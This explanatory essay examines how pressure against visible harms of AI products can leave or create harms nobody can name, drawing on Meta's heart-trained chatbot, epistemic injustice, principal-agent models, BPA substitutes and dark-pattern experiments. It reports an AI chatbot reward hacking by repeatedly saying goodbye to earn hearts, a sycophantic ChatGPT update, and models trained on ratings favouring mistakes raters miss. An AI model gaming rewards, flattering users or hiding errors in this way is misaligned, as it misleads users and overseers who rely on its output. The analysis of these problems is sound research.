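# How pressure against visible harms can push deployed AI toward harms nobody can name

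## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that run chatbots, social media feeds and other AI products revise them all the time, partly in response to complaints, press coverage and lawsuits. These give a company a reason to remove visible harms, meaning harms that users, overseers or the public can recognise and trace to the product. The same pressure might have no effect on unnamed harms, which neither the people affected nor overseers can yet describe as harms or trace to the product. It might even favour them, since a product that harms people without their noticing draws no complaints. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, simply because the company keeps whichever versions cause it the least trouble.

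The best-known case of a harm without a name is Carmita Wood's. Wood started work at a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966 and became an administrative assistant there five years later. In that job she regularly dealt with a professor who, as Clanchy recounts in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (2023), kept touching her and making sexual gestures in front of her. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic pain in one arm. She asked for a transfer, did not get it, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were personal, and the state denied her claim.

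In 1975 Wood took her story to Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. Farley's students had been describing similar experiences in their summer jobs. Her colleague Karen Sauvigné later recalled that every one of the women had had such an experience and that "none of us had ever told anyone before" (quoted in Baker, *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, 2005). The group planned a public meeting and needed a name for the problem. According to Blakemore, they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment". Their press release of 3 April, Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné's *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (1975), contains one of the earliest printed uses of the phrase. A month later 275 women came to the meeting.

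The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood her central example of hermeneutical injustice. A person suffers it when she cannot make an important experience intelligible, to herself or to others, because people like her have had too little part in shaping shared concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives another example, postnatal depression before doctors recognised it as a medical condition. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, orders such cases by how widely the experience can be understood. She puts Wood at one extreme, without an adequate concept even for her own use. She puts Joe, a character in an Ian McEwan novel, at the other. Joe knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him and could explain it to almost anyone except the police, whose form has no category for it.

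Wood may not belong at the extreme where Fricker puts her. Berenstain, in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, points out that Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" at her hearing and had complained about him to his superior before she left the job. Berenstain adds that Black women had been describing this kind of abuse by employers for generations. The complaint to the superior seems the strongest evidence, because Wood made it before she met Farley's group. If Berenstain is right, Wood understood what was happening and the people in charge ignored her. That problem differs from a harm nobody can describe, and its remedy is to listen to complaints that have already been made. The women at Cornell clearly did not know, until they compared notes, that it had happened to all of them.

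Fricker calls a missing concept an injustice only when a group's exclusion explains it, and treats other gaps as bad luck. The question about AI products does not need that condition, because a chatbot could harm socially advantaged people as much as anyone in a way nobody has words for yet.

### How the product feedback loop works

A company learns what its chatbot does to people largely through a product feedback loop, in which it releases a version, measures how users react, and uses the reactions to choose or train the next one. OpenAI and Meta have described parts of theirs.

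The loop begins with candidate versions of the model. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one updated model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, others concern whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the resulting model.

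Evidence of what users like comes partly from their ratings, which are scarce. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, as Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). So the Meta team trained a preference model on a million replies, a tenth of which had earned hearts, to estimate the probability that a given reply would earn one. The model can score replies that no user has seen. The team picked hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, which ties the rating to an engagement metric.

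The preference model supplies a reward signal during training and a forecast before a release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once real users got each version. Han and colleagues conclude that a company could use the forecast to avoid releasing a version that would lose hearts, but they recommend doing this only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

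A candidate that passes the internal checks goes into an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, choices between two answers side by side, and usage. Meta's team tested three versions that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts, against baseline | Helpfulness score, against baseline | Replies containing "bye" | Visible reward hacking |
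|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% | No |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% | No |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% | Yes |

Reward hacking means earning the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the aggressive version had learned this pattern, so it said goodbye repeatedly, even to someone typing gibberish. The moderate version did not do this, and the team thought it struck a healthy balance.

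With hearts on 0.1% of messages, a million replies from the baseline earn about 1,000 hearts, and a million from the moderate version earn about 1,097. No user could notice that difference, but the A/B test detected it. These tests can detect very small differences, but only in what the company has decided to count.

A public controversy after a release can make a company withdraw the version, as OpenAI did with an over-flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. It can also lead the company to add a test for the offending behaviour, which every later candidate has to pass. A harm that has never caused a controversy may have no test of its own, so a version that does this harm can still be released if its ratings are good enough.

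### Four reasons why a harm draws no complaint

Every part of the loop that responds to harm depends on somebody reacting to that harm. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a complaint into naming (seeing that one has been injured), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that person for a remedy). Most injuries never get past the early steps, so no court or company hears of them. With AI products, this can happen in at least four ways.

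Sometimes nobody notices a harm. If a shopping assistant leaves the cheapest seller out of its answer, the buyer loses money but doesn't know to complain, because she never saw the other offer. Felstiner and colleagues give the more serious example of people living downwind of a nuclear test site who have cancer and do not know it.

People can also notice that something is wrong and blame something else. A man might talk to a companion chatbot (one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support) every evening, see less and less of his friends, and blame his loneliness on a new job or a long winter. He might even be right, so it is hard to know what to infer when he doesn't complain about the chatbot. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when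 they stopped thinking of it as part of the job.

A third possibility is that people feel the harm but lack the words to describe it. Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test that could check this impression. Ordinary users are less equipped than expert testers to identify such a problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined how 32 AI products ask for feedback and found that the forms were often hard to find and unclearly worded. Such forms don't help users who already struggle to say what is wrong. The paper also cites an analysis of ChatGPT's feedback interface, which found that it discourages users from discussing problems with one another. A thumbs-down goes to the company, and other users don't see it. That seems a serious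 limitation, given that the women at Cornell found their term by talking to one another.

Finally, each person's share of the harm can be too small to report. Meta's moderate version added about one "bye" for every eighty replies and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user said that his day was going badly, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on his mind. The moderate version left the question out and offered a list of resources, and nobody files a complaint about that. If this is a harm, it is a diffuse one, small on each occasion and spread over many people. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes the related argument that individual reports can reveal a harm, but someone has to combine them before anyone can act on them.

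A company that wanted to hear about more harms could pool small reports and write better reporting forms. Better forms would help people who feel that something is wrong but can't say what. Neither step would help the buyer who never saw the cheaper offer.

### What pressure might do to the other harms

Suppose complaints about a visible harm lead a company to change its product, and that harm falls. The harms nobody can name could then rise, stay the same, or fall too.

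If harms that nobody can name go up when visible harms come under pressure, the outcome is displacement. The reasoning is that organisations fix only what they can see, while the company still wants hearts and returning users as much as before. Once it has closed off one way of getting them, it may settle on versions that use another way nobody objects to. Supporting this claim would require a measure of the unnamed harm that does not depend on complaints or ratings. That measure would have to rise after the pressure began, and rise more than it did in similar products that came under no such pressure. Without the comparison, the rise might only mean that more people were using chatbots for more things.

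Leftover harm is the outcome in which visible harm falls and the independent measure of unnamed harm stays flat. It is easy to mistake for displacement. If a product does ten units of visible harm and five of unnamed harm, and public pressure removes the ten, unnamed harm goes from a third of the total to all of it without growing. An observer who looked only at the remaining harms might well conclude that the pressure had selected for hidden ones.

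In a joint improvement, the independent measure falls too. One would expect this when both harms have the same cause and the company removes that cause instead of the symptom.

Meta's three versions show how such a comparison might go. Moving from the aggressive version to the moderate one removed the visible problem, the repeated goodbyes. It also cut the loss in helpfulness from 16% to 4%, which looks like joint improvement. Follow-up questions fell by about the same amount in both versions, which looks like leftover harm, if fewer questions are a harm. The gain in hearts over the baseline shrank from 28% to 9.7%, as expected, because the team had lowered the weight on hearts, the cause of the problem. A company that kept the weight high and penalised only the symptom, the word "bye", might have got a different result.

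### Finding evidence of something without a name

Sceptics and believers can't learn anything by arguing over examples of unnamed harms, because whoever gives an example has named the harm. A sceptic can say of every known case that people eventually found the harm, and a believer can always appeal to harms that no one is able to produce.

Felstiner and colleagues faced a version of this problem with the shipyard workers. To find out why some sick workers don't know they are sick, a researcher has to tell them apart from the healthy ones, but asking about their symptoms may make them aware. Researchers can avoid this by using evidence that doesn't depend on the person's awareness. For example, they can read loan contracts to find buyers with unfair terms. Or suppose that 30% of people exposed to some dose of radiation will develop cancer, and only 10% of an exposed group know they are sick.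 Then about a fifth of the group is sick without knowing it, though a researcher couldn't tell from these figures which people those are.

For AI products, usable evidence has to come from similar places. Some harms went unrecognised for years before they were named, so researchers can look back at what companies were measuring in the meantime and what public pressure did. But this sample contains only harms that somebody eventually spotted, and the ones still unspotted are probably harder to see. In an experiment, a researcher can build in a harm that the subjects don't know about and watch whether they object. Experiments give much better control, but a researcher can only plant a harm she has already thought of. Other harms show up only in statistics, because no single user or conversation would reveal them, and only if someone chose to count the right thing.

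Choosing what to count is hard. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that many audits of AI systems assume harms can be specified in advance, outside real use, and are the same for everyone in a group and stable over time. These assumptions are less likely to hold for a chatbot that adapts to each user. An auditor who sends it test questions for an afternoon may miss harms that develop over months with one person.

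It is also unclear who decides whether something is a harm when the person affected does not object. Felstiner and colleagues define an injury as any experience that the person disvalues, but someone who does not know about an effect cannot disvalue it yet. The natural fix is to ask whether they would object if they knew. The people downwind of the test site obviously would, but a user whose chatbot has stopped asking follow-up questions might not mind, or might prefer it. So a shift in the statistics is not evidence of an unnamed harm until someone connects it to people's money, their health, or something else they would mind losing.

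## Theory: when fixing visible problems hides others

Commercial pressure might help make AI safer. Shlegeris (2022) argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that if AI grows powerful gradually, many of its faults will appear first in products too weak to cause a catastrophe, and industry will work hard to fix them. Safety researchers should then focus on whatever industry won't fix by default. A more pessimistic view is that industry will fix the faults people can see and very little else.

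### Why a company would stop at the visible problems

Facebook's newsfeed shows how this might happen. If the feed favours whatever gets clicks, users end up reading things they wish they hadn't, and they know it. They complain or drift away, so Facebook has a reason to try a different metric, as it has done. If the feed instead shows people only opinions they already hold, the arrangement lasts longer because each user is happy with her own feed. But she can see how other people's feeds affect them, so the company still faces some pressure. A problem that nobody notices, or that everyone attributes to something else, creates no pressure. A company that revises its product until the complaints stop will therefore leave those problems unfixed.

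The argument so far supports only the claim that hidden problems remain after visible ones are fixed. Displacement also requires a reason why the revisions would add hidden problems. Misinformation is a possible example. A platform blamed for spreading false stories may promote official sources instead. When official sources are wrong, they are often wrong together, so a user who checks one against another won't find the error. That is plausible, but official sources are presumably wrong less often than the stories they replaced, so someone would have to count the errors before and after to know whether users ended up worse informed.

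In a clearer example, a software executive who wants fewer errors pays developers for any change that lowers the number of error messages on her dashboard and fines them for any change that raises it. A developer can lower the number by fixing a bug, which might take days, or by deleting the line of code that reports it, which takes a minute. Before long, the program fails without showing an error. Customers are no better off, and over time they are probably worse off, because the company no longer finds out about its bugs. The executive's rewards are enough to cause this, even if no developer intends it.

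Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles her scheme. Raters catch some kinds of mistake and consistently overlook others, so training on their ratings will favour answers with mistakes they overlook over answers with mistakes they catch. This happens even in a model too simple to plan deception.

Critics of this argument point out that ratings also remove real faults. Say the executive's program has 100 bugs, all reported on the dashboard, and the developers fix the 40 easy ones and hide the other 60 from it. The program now has 60 hidden bugs where it had none, which is displacement, but it has 40 fewer bugs overall. If the developers had fixed 90 and hidden 10, few customers would object to the scheme. What share of faults a given kind of pressure fixes, and what share it hides, is therefore an empirical question.

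Defenders reply that companies will do the fixing anyway. Customers report faults, engineers log bugs and hired testers find more, so a safety researcher who improves training on ratings adds little. Some defenders also think it close to certain that fixing faults as they appear will fail for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This may be good advice about where researchers should spend their time, but the critics still seem right about how much hiding goes on in the products companies sell today.

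The argument also has an optimistic version, in which a service like Facebook ends up maximising its users' total welfare and taking a share of it. Markets do this only under fairly narrow conditions, which don't hold when the seller is a monopolist or when customers can't tell what the product is doing to them.

### A model with one visible and one unnamed harm

A small model makes the argument exact. Let x stand for a version of the product, G(x) for the company's commercial gain from it, V(x) for the visible harm it does and U(x) for the unnamed harm. The number λ is the strength of public pressure, meaning how much gain the company would give up to get rid of one unit of visible harm. The company picks the version that maximises

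G(x) − λV(x).

Unnamed harm is missing from this formula because nobody complains about it.

Raising λ can never raise visible harm. To see this, let x be the company's choice under pressure λ, and let y be its choice under some higher pressure μ. Each is the best choice at its own level of pressure, so

G(x) − λV(x) ≥ G(y) − λV(y)

G(y) − μV(y) ≥ G(x) − μV(x).

Adding the two lines cancels every G and leaves (μ − λ)(V(x) − V(y)) ≥ 0. Since μ is larger than λ, V(y) can't be larger than V(x).

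The proof holds for any set of versions, as long as the company has a best choice among them. It puts no limit on U in either direction. Suppose the company can choose among three versions, with these made-up numbers:

| Version | G | V | U | Total harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1 with U penalised too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
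| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Without public pressure, the company picks A. At λ = 1 it picks B, and unnamed harm rises from 1 to 7. Despite this displacement, total harm falls from 9 to 8, so the public is slightly better off if a unit of each harm is equally bad. That improvement depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If B caused 9 units of unnamed harm instead of 7, the company would still pick it, and total harm would rise to 10.

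The public would prefer C, but no amount of pressure on visible harm will make the company choose it. B and C do the same visible harm, so B beats C by 3 points at every value of λ. The company moves to C only if it is penalized for unnamed harm too. In the last column, each unit of unnamed harm carries the same penalty as a unit of visible harm, and C wins. With λ at 1, any weight on unnamed harm above one half is enough. An inspector who found 60% of the unnamed harm in every version, and penalized the company for it, would do as well in this example as one who found it all.

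A second example keeps the gain and visible harm of A and B and changes only the unnamed harm. A′ has G = 10, V = 8 and U = 8, and B′ has G = 8, V = 1 and U = 1. The company again moves from A′ to B′ at λ = 1, but now unnamed harm also falls, from 8 to 1, which makes the move a joint improvement. In both examples the company gives up 2 units of gain and visible harm falls by 7, so someone who saw only the company's earnings and the complaints against it couldn't tell which had happened.

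### Substitutes and shared causes

We would expect the move from A′ to B′ if both harms had the same cause. In the aggressive version of Meta's chatbot, the repeated goodbyes and most of the lost helpfulness seem to have shared a cause. Christiano (2016), in *Optimizing the news feed*, separates choosing what a feed should optimise for from finding an algorithm that achieves it. Complaints seem more likely to reduce unnamed harms if they make a company change the goal than if they only make it patch the algorithm.

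The move from A to B is what one would expect if the harms were substitutes, so that the company could make up for losing one by doing more of the other. Suppose a companion chatbot brings users back in two ways. It sends pushy notifications, which they resent, and it subtly discourages them from seeing friends, which they don't notice. Call the amounts a and b, and let the company's gain be

12(a + b) − (a + b)² − a² − b².

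Users have limited time, so the (a + b)² term makes each tactic less valuable the more the company uses the other. The last two terms make each tactic less effective the more the company uses it. If nobody complains, the company sets both a and b to 2. If complaints cost it λ per unit of notifications, the best amounts are a = 2 − λ/3 and b = 2 + λ/6. At λ = 6, the company sends no notifications and has raised discouragement from 2 to 3.

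Half of what the pressure removed has come back in a form that users don't notice. Users are worse off overall only if a unit of discouragement does more than twice the harm of a unit of notifications. Without the (a + b)² term, b would not change, and the result would be leftover harm. Notifications and discouragement could also both fall. If the chatbot discourages people mostly in conversations that a notification started, fewer notifications would mean less discouragement.

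Economists know this problem from workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and opponents of such pay feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out. (Some teachers respond in cruder ways. In 1989 one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students the answers.)

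For a teacher who would do some work on thinking skills even without a bonus, and a test that measures work on basic skills perfectly, the best bonus per unit of that work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is what it gains from a little more effort on thinking skills. The C terms describe how tiresome the teacher finds the work, and their ratio is the effort on thinking skills that she drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. Suppose B₁ is 2 and B₂ is 3. If she drops half a unit of effort on thinking skills, the best bonus is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If she drops a whole unit, the best bonus is −1, so the school would do better to discourage extra work on the test. If the tasks help each other and she adds half a unit, the best bonus is 3.5. When the scores are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus shrinks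 towards zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who can easily check whether a builder finished on time but not whether he took care over the details. They show that if the job is worthless without that care, and the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. Any such bonus would lead him to put all his effort into speed.

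If the public is like the employer and an AI company is like the worker, then ending complaints about visible harms is like replacing a bonus with a fixed payment. The fixed payment works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only because they assume that people enjoy their work up to a point and will take some care without a bonus. A company that hears no complaints, however, still wants commercial gain, so in the earlier example it would pick A, which has the highest total harm of the three options. Another of their results seems more useful. They found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the rest, so that a bonus for measured work doesn't draw effort away from unmeasured work. In an AI company, this might mean that the staff who look for unknown harms shouldn't also have to keep complaint numbers down.

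A more recent theorem, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), looks bleaker. If everything people care about uses up part of a limited budget, an AI system that maximises a goal covering only some of those things will drive the rest down to the lowest possible level. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper.

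The lowest possible level need not be a disaster, though. In another of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty, but the system maximises only happiness and ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That is a loss for people who started with 3 units of each and a small gain for people who started with 2 of each. The losses could have been much larger if the example had allowed beauty to fall below zero.

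Applied to a company, the theorem implies that unnamed harm will be left over, because the company's goal omits it both before and after the public starts complaining. If the company had already maximized its goal, and reducing unnamed harm always worked against that goal, then unnamed harm would be at its maximum before the first complaint, and pressure couldn't make it worse. Pressure can displace harm into unnamed forms only if the company still has room to do more unnamed harm, which is probably true of most real companies.

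### Bisphenol A and its replacements

Manufacturers use bisphenol A, or BPA, to make hard plastics and the protective coatings in food cans. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* (2024) recounts the public outcry that followed studies linking BPA to cancers, diabetes and reproductive problems. In the 2000s governments around the world banned it from some products, especially baby bottles, and "BPA-free" labels soon appeared almost everywhere. Manufacturers often replaced BPA with a close chemical relative, bisphenol S or bisphenol F, but buyers can't tell from the label which substitute a product contains.

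Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of the two substitutes, 25 of which used only laboratory tests outside living animals. Most of the studies looked at hormonal activity and found potencies of the same order of magnitude as BPA's, which still allows for large differences. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* (2021) reports average potencies, based on how strongly each chemical binds to oestrogen receptors, of 1.07 times BPA's for bisphenol F and 0.32 times for bisphenol S. By that measure, replacing BPA with an equal amount of bisphenol S would cut the effect by about two-thirds, while replacing it with bisphenol F would leave the effect about the same.

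According to *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* (2020), however, bisphenol S is probably worse than BPA for the reproductive system, although it seems the least likely of the bisphenols to damage DNA or weaken the immune system. So it is hard to say whether replacing BPA with bisphenol S raised or lowered total harm.

The link to public pressure is fairly clear. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* says companies made more bisphenol S and bisphenol F in response to restrictions and concerns about BPA. It also cites an American study that found BPA in 96% of urine samples, bisphenol S in 89% and bisphenol F in 67%, so people were taking in the substitutes as well as BPA.

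Manufacturers could also choose materials that are not bisphenols. *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F* (2025) lists polypropylene and polyethylene among the materials that replaced BPA in some uses. If those materials are safer, they correspond to version C in the model, and bisphenol S corresponds to version B. A polypropylene bottle and a product containing bisphenol S can both be labeled "BPA-free", so a shopper who cares only about BPA gives the manufacturer no reason to choose polypropylene.

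For shoppers, this is displacement, because they exchanged a risk they had heard of for one they hadn't. It is a weaker example of a harm that nobody can name, because the substitutes resemble BPA, whose effects on hormones were already familiar, so toxicologists knew which tests to run. Even so, *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* (2026) finds that the substitutes' effects remain much less well understood than BPA's. If a chatbot company replaced one way of holding people's attention with another, the new method might not resemble the old one at all, and researchers would have less idea what to test for.

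### Legible and illegible problems

Pressure to fix visible problems can also lead companies to release an AI system sooner. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so they are unlikely to allow a system's release until it is solved. An AI helping terrorists build biological weapons is an example. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may well release a system that still has them. Dai argues that solving the legible problems removes leaders' reasons to wait, so the system comes out sooner and researchers have less time to work on the illegible ones.

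Dai is concerned with threats to humanity's survival and not with consumer products, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose a system would do 8 units of visible harm and 5 of unnamed harm a month, and the company won't release anything that does more than 2 units of visible harm. While the company holds it back, the system harms nobody. Then engineers bring the visible harm down to 1. The system has become much safer, with total harm down from 13 units to 6, and the company releases it. The public now suffers 6 units of harm a month instead of none. The product's unnamed harm is merely left over, but the unnamed harm people actually suffer has gone from 0 to 5. (This leaves out whatever good the system does, which could easily be worth more than 6 units.)

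Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do more harm than good where human survival is at stake, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, replied that he worried less about lost time than about the fixes themselves, because progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. His main example was training on human ratings. This displacement could occur even if fixing legible problems didn't lead to earlier releases.

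Some of Dai's readers distrusted any argument that a real improvement is bad because of how people will respond to it. Such an argument could be made against almost any improvement, and the usual answer is to make the improvement and deal with the response separately. But the case against making AI more capable is similar, because a more capable AI also does most of its harm only if someone releases it before it is safe. Anyone who accepts that case needs some other reason to reject Dai's.

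A more serious objection is that leaders may not wait for legible problems to be solved at all. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public. About a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Dai answered that the argument still holds for whichever problems do delay a release. That seems correct, but it makes the argument much narrower. If companies release systems with well-known problems anyway, solving those problems won't bring the release forward by much.

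Legibility also comes in degrees, and working on a half-understood problem often helps other people understand it. Dai acknowledges a related argument by Christiano that some obscure problems can't be solved until researchers have solved more obvious ones. Training today's models on human ratings might then teach researchers what they will need to know to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Dai responds by asking whether there are even more obscure problems that would be better to work on.

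Several readers asked for examples of illegible problems. Dai had left them out on purpose, expecting most people to misunderstand them or dismiss them as not real problems. Dai later published a list of problems that had needed explaining over the years, and noted that some had become more legible in that time.

The ChatGPT update of April 2025, which flattered users, partly fits Dai's account. OpenAI released it despite its testers' unease, but withdrew it within days, once users described the problem publicly. So a chatbot problem that becomes clear only after release can still be fixed if someone eventually describes it. Dai's argument is stronger for systems that a company could not withdraw and for harms that are permanent by the time anyone notices them.

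## Experiments on people: which manipulative designs provoke a backlash

In the model with one visible and one unnamed harm, the company could move to version B, which earned nearly as much as version A and drew far fewer complaints. Researchers can test whether companies have a similar option with real products. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

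### An identity-theft plan that nobody had asked for

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, recruited 1,963 US adults for what looked like a survey about privacy. After about ten minutes of questions and a sham calculation of their "privacy propensity score", all participants read that they had a heightened concern about privacy and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for an identity-theft protection plan. The plan would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month, depending on the group. It was fictitious, but participants had good reason to think they would owe the money unless they declined.

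How hard it was to decline varied at random. The control group saw one screen with two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline".

In the mild design, people chose between "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". Those who chose "Other options" had to pick between "I do not want to protect my data or credit history" and a sentence accepting the plan. If they still refused, a third screen listed reasons for refusing, such as "My credit rating is already bad". Anyone who disliked all the reasons had to type their own or change their mind and accept.

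The aggressive design began with the same two screens. It then showed three pages about the dangers of identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, where the only choices were to accept the plan or read more. The next screen had people confirm that they wanted to decline. The answers were "Yes" and "No, cancel", and choosing "No, cancel" accepted the plan. People who chose "Yes" still had to give a reason for declining.

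| Design | Accepted the plan | Mood (7 = most aggravated) | Wrote an angry comment | Quit the survey | Interest in another study (out of 7) | Felt free to refuse (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | 2.96 | 5.7% | – | 4.46 | 6.21 |
| Mild | 25.8% | 3.05 | 6.1% | 1.5% | 4.11 | 5.81 |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 3.94 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 3.97 | 4.74 |

The mild design got 2.3 times as many acceptances as the control, and the aggressive one got 3.7 times as many. If people who quit count as having declined, the acceptance rates are 25% and 37%. Most of the mild design's effect came from its first screen, which produced 117 of its 155 acceptances.

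The aggressive design clearly annoyed people. It more than doubled the share of angry comments, and one person in nine quit, giving up payment for a survey they had nearly finished. The mild design did not differ significantly from the control on mood or anger. But people who had seen it felt less free to refuse and were less interested in taking part in another study, and it reduced that interest about as much as the aggressive design did. A firm that only counted complaints would see nothing wrong with the mild design, though it might find a problem if it also tracked whether customers came back.

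The extra annoyance came entirely from people who declined. Those who accepted the plan under the aggressive design were in no worse a mood than those who accepted it in the control group, partly because the screens stopped as soon as someone accepted, and about two-thirds of them accepted on the first screen. So the people who ended up with the plan had little to complain about that day.

### What a firm that fears complaints would do

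We can apply the earlier model here by measuring the firm's gain as sign-ups per hundred visitors and the visible harm as angry comments per hundred. Moving from the aggressive design to the mild one loses the firm about 16 sign-ups and spares it about 7 angry customers, so the firm prefers the mild design once an angry customer costs it as much as 2.4 sign-ups bring in. It would prefer the control design only if an angry customer cost it as much as about 37 sign-ups bring in. That second figure is very rough, since the difference in anger between mild and control could easily be chance, but complaints that expensive are hard to imagine.

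Public pressure would therefore push the firm to the mild design, and the firm would probably stay with it. If the control group's 11.3% sign-up rate reflects real demand, the aggressive design produces about 31 unwanted sign-ups per hundred visitors and the mild one about 14. The switch would reduce anger and remove more than half of the unwanted sign-ups, so it would not be displacement. It would become displacement if the firm also spread the mild design to products where it had previously been honest. If each product had a hundred visitors, a firm that dropped the aggressive design on one product and used the mild one on three would go from about 31 unwanted sign-ups to about 43.

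All of this is about firms' incentives. Luguri and Strahilevitz didn't observe any firms, let alone one switching from an aggressive design to a mild one. They suspect that companies' own A/B tests have already shown that dark patterns are profitable, and that companies keep the results secret.

Tripling the price did not significantly change acceptance under any of the designs, possibly because six free months of a more expensive plan seemed like a better gift. The firm could therefore triple the harm without significantly reducing acceptance. For every hundred visitors, the mild design's unwanted sign-ups would cost about $43 a month at the lower price and $130 at the higher one.

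Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) added a second experiment with 3,777 people in the journal version of the article. This time each person saw at most a few dark patterns, and the plan cost $8.99 or $38.99 a month after one free month. Acceptance was 19.8% at the low price and 17.3% at the high one, again not a significant difference.

Some designs in this experiment left people happier than the control did. One put the price in small grey print at the bottom of the page. Another displayed a message that only three trial memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds. A firm that judged its designs by customers' mood would have picked these over the honest control.

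Half the participants in the experiment had to answer the question "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of them said yes, which meant accepting the plan, but only half of those later told the researchers they had accepted it. So about one in six of the people asked had signed up without realising it. People who spent longer on the question were less keen to take part in further research, presumably because they had noticed that something was wrong with the question.

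However, both experiments measured the backlash within minutes, and no participant was billed. A harm that draws no complaint at sign-up can still draw one months later, at least when a charge appears on a bank statement. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it had deceptively enrolled millions of people in Prime and deliberately made cancelling hard. According to the University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive*, the case ended in a $2.5 billion settlement, with $1.5 billion in refunds and a ban on such practices.

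Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that the law treat a design as unlawful if it more than doubles the acceptance rate of a neutral design. This rule wouldn't depend on complaints. Both of their designs would fail the test, including the one that didn't anger people.

### Cookie banners under European privacy law

If firms switch to subtler designs under pressure, the change should be visible in cookie banners, which European regulators have been trying to make less manipulative for years. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires free and informed consent before a website tracks visitors with cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked 680 popular UK sites and found that only 11.8% met the minimal requirements they drew from the law. In an experiment with 40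 people, removing the opt-out button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, which gives sites a good reason to hide it.

Later studies looked at sites that do let visitors refuse cookies. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the 500 most popular German sites, in which 86% of those with a "reject" option used visual cues to steer people towards accepting. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a study of 97,000 EU sites, in which 65.4% of those with a reject option set analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor refused.

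The second result is more worrying, because a visitor who clicks "reject" and sees the banner disappear will normally assume that the rejection worked. But sites were tracking people without asking long before they had banners, and visitors couldn't see that either. So the tracking itself looks like a harm that predates the law, though the law may have added false reassurance.

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, make the stronger claim that dark patterns in cookie banners evolved into subtler and legally more ambiguous forms as regulators paid more attention. They built a tool to detect ten familiar patterns and nine that they call newly evolved, and ran it on 14,000 sites. The nine include fake opt-outs and obstacles to withdrawing consent. Sites with such obstacles set 25% more cookies on average.

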